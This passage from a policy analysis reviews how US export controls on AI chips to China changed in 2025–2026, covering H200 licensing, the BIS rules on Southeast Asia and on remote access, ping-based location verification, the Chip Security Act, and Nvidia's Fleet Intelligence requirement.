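"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" predicted more smuggling partly on the assumption that the American performance threshold would stay fixed. For a while, the rules became tighter instead. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia had shipped a million of them in 2024, according to Reuters. The government relented that summer. Even with the H20 available, Grunewald and Fist judged the best banned chip to be about seven times as powerful for training as the best legal one.

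US policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider applications for chips up to the H200's level case by case. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that the Chinese customer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

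Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived, partly because Beijing was slow to let them in. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August, China allowed the first imports, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company is understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips have to stay outside mainland China.

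Sales then picked up, with Nvidia selling China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is three quarters of the two-year gap in the Malaysian trade figures. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule had made the sales possible, but they still depended on Nvidia choosing to sell and Beijing allowing the imports.

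Grunewald and Aird's 2023 reasoning about the A800 and H800 implies that a steady supply of legal H200s should remove most of the motive to smuggle H100s and H200s. It would do less to reduce the motive to smuggle Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300s in the Taiwanese case, which the January rule does not cover. But from mid-November, Chinese buyers could no longer count on a legal supply of H200s.

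Legal sales also make smuggling harder to detect. In 2023, an H100 in China was itself a sign of smuggling. Since August 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre may have been sold under licence, and only its serial number and sales records could show whether it was.

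## What the US government did, and the turn to location verification

A central record of chip owners would help distinguish licensed H200s from smuggled ones. The CNAS paper listed such a registry first among its four recommendations, but there is no public sign that BIS set one up. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist again proposed a similar measure, a duty to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership, which they thought BIS could impose under its existing powers. Almost a year later, Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that "we have no idea where" the most advanced chips go.

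BIS had come closer in early 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule offered some data-centre operators a general authorization to import chips. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country, and BIS named signals sent by the chips as one way to do this. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

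A registry would have made the scale of smuggling in 2024 much easier to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that it had listed 5 million chips abroad and that 140,000 of them, the median estimate for that year, were missing. The probability that a randomly chosen chip was missing would be 0.028. The paper's sampling formula gives ln(0.1) / ln(0.972), so about 82 honest checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS made twelve times as many end-use checks in 2021. If only 10,000 chips were missing, the bottom of the estimated range, BIS would need about 1,150 checks for the same chance.

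A larger sample would also help BIS estimate how many chips are smuggled. If it checked 1,000 chips and could not find 28 of them, it could estimate the total number smuggled at roughly 100,000 to 200,000 with 95 percent confidence, a much narrower range than in the June 2025 estimate.

### Licences for Southeast Asia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually adopted a requirement similar to the second recommendation, which was a licence or reporting requirement for large exports. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS describes these as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the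 United States and the exporter reports the transaction. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns and controls their customers.

The rule took effect before public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

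Fist and Grunewald wanted a rule based on the size of the order, whereas this rule depends mainly on the country. Basing it on the country makes it more effective against small shell companies. A company in Malaysia that buys 100 chips a year might have stayed below the thresholds they suggested in 2023, but its supplier now needs a licence. But smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list.

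The CNAS paper named nine countries and proposed that their governments check buyers, not that the list be used for licensing. The new rule covers four of them: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were already subject to the October 2023 licence requirement, which the new rule restores in place of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. India, the Philippines and Taiwan remain outside the rule, although the Super Micro case and the Taiwanese B300 case both involve people in Taiwan. Brazil was not on the paper's list.

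The reports on American-owned buyers will give BIS a partial record of where chips have gone, a small piece of the registry it lacks. But an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is legitimate, since several of the prosecutions concern chips that front companies allegedly bought inside the United States.

### Other governments, and BIS's budget

The third recommendation was to offer other governments inducements to check buyers, but the November rule relies more on threats. BIS writes that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or blacklisting of the companies involved. Singapore joined BIS in checking Megaspeed, and Singapore and Taiwan have prosecuted alleged smugglers. But those steps followed specific suspicions, whereas the paper had proposed routine checks.

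The CNAS paper had called for a larger BIS budget, but in the middle of 2025 the budget was still $191 million, the same as in 2023. By then the White House had requested $313 million for 2026, an increase more than double the one the paper sought, and Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant it.

They argued that the extra money would probably pay for itself in fines, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. They also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

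### Remote access

None of the four recommendations dealt with Chinese companies that rent export-controlled chips abroad. This was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

The November rule narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence for any controlled chips that it knows will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the measure that the October 2023 rule uses to decide which chips to control.

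The new limit can be converted into a number of chips by using an older BIS exception. Export Compliance Daily gives that exception's annual cap as 26,900,000 points per buyer, and rebuilding.tech gives it as 1,700 H100s. Each H100 therefore counts for about 15,800 points, and the new limit equals about 758 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading general-purpose model, but enough for many of the single-purpose models that worried CNAS in 2024.

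The rule adds together data centres that function as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. It also covers chips that an operator switches to Chinese customers after importing them. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

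The new limit could give Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips more reason to buy smuggled ones.

### How a chip can show where it is

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed six measures, including location verification, which the CNAS paper had also left out of its recommendations. The other five were stricter customer checks by chip companies and their distributors, the notification requirement, more intelligence work on smuggling, rewards and private lawsuits to encourage whistleblowers, and the larger BIS budget. For location verification, they suggested that chip designers write software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. BIS could make regular proof a condition of the export licence.

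The leading method is ping-based verification, also called delay-based verification. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret cryptographic key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the exchange takes *t* seconds, the signal has had time to cover 200,000 × *t* kilometres there and back, so the chip can be at most half that far away. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

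200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

Congestion or a roundabout cable route lengthens the delay, which makes the chip seem further away. Making a distant chip seem close would require a faster signal, and physics limits how fast a signal can travel. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply through fibre would take at least 26. Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan is harder, because the mainland is less than 200 kilometres away at the nearest point. The server would have to be close to the chip and get its reply within a millisecond or two.

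Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which quotes Grunewald on the method, says GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which machines keep checking that their neighbours are still there. This can show only that a group of machines has stayed together, not where it is, so smugglers would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

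IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* made an early estimate that a software-only, ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It also recommended combining the system with a chip registry, so that regulators could compare a chip's location with where it was supposed to be.

### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

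Mail-in inspections, the CNAS paper's cheap way of making random checks, failed on security.

CSET then compared the two remaining methods on cost. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Pings' advantage should grow as companies export more chips, because an inspector's work grows with the number of visits.

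CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the IAPS estimate. It concludes that location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Pings can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an account of CSET's work in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also do not show who is using a chip, so they do not help enforce the new limit on remote access.

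Smugglers could also keep a chip offline. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not whether someone had taken it to China. Broken chips would also stop responding, so breakdowns would cause the same problem here as in a registry. At the failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed, about 250,000 of 5 million chips would stop responding every year. Someone would have to inspect many of them in person, and CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up leads.

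CSET advises letting companies choose their own method at first, then having BIS decide after a trial period whether to require one. It wants a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, which amounts to a registry. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, rather than companies with an interest in the result.

### The Chip Security Act

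Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location verification. The Senate version gave the government 180 days to impose the requirement and then called for a study of further security measures, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Accounts differ on whether it passed by voice vote or 42 to 0.

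The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows much more time. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable and with techniques already feasible when the law takes effect. Chips already abroad would apparently be exempt until they were passed on, as with the registry proposed in 2023.

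The Act would let the Commerce Department choose among about four mechanisms, including on-site audits. It could therefore become law without any chip ever having to report its location.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act are trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act had not become law by then.

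### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Dorsey also reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, and CSET judged it feasible.

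Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would not work at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct, but it concerns remote access more than smuggling. Catching a smuggler only requires learning that a chip has left Singapore, which periodic checks could show without real-time tracking.

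Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids such things. This slightly overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one voluntarily. The clause also doesn't rule out flaws in the verification software that hackers could exploit, which are a risk with any new software.

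Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the simpler criticism that smugglers can prepare for the bill's "periodic" on-site audits if they know when the inspectors are coming. Such preparation might involve dummy servers and swapped stickers, as alleged in the Super Micro case. The CNAS paper had relied on random selection and short deadlines for this reason. However, "periodic" does not rule out random audits, and the Commerce Department could require them when it writes the regulations.

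### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking software. The software is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

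The requirement targets the right kind of company, since a cloud front was the largest smuggling route in the 2023 forecast. But Fleet Intelligence covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than smugglers probably took to China in 2024 alone. According to Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, it relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200. Cloud companies also keep the location data themselves except when BIS audits them, so a front company would hold its own data. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or what will happen to customers who refuse.
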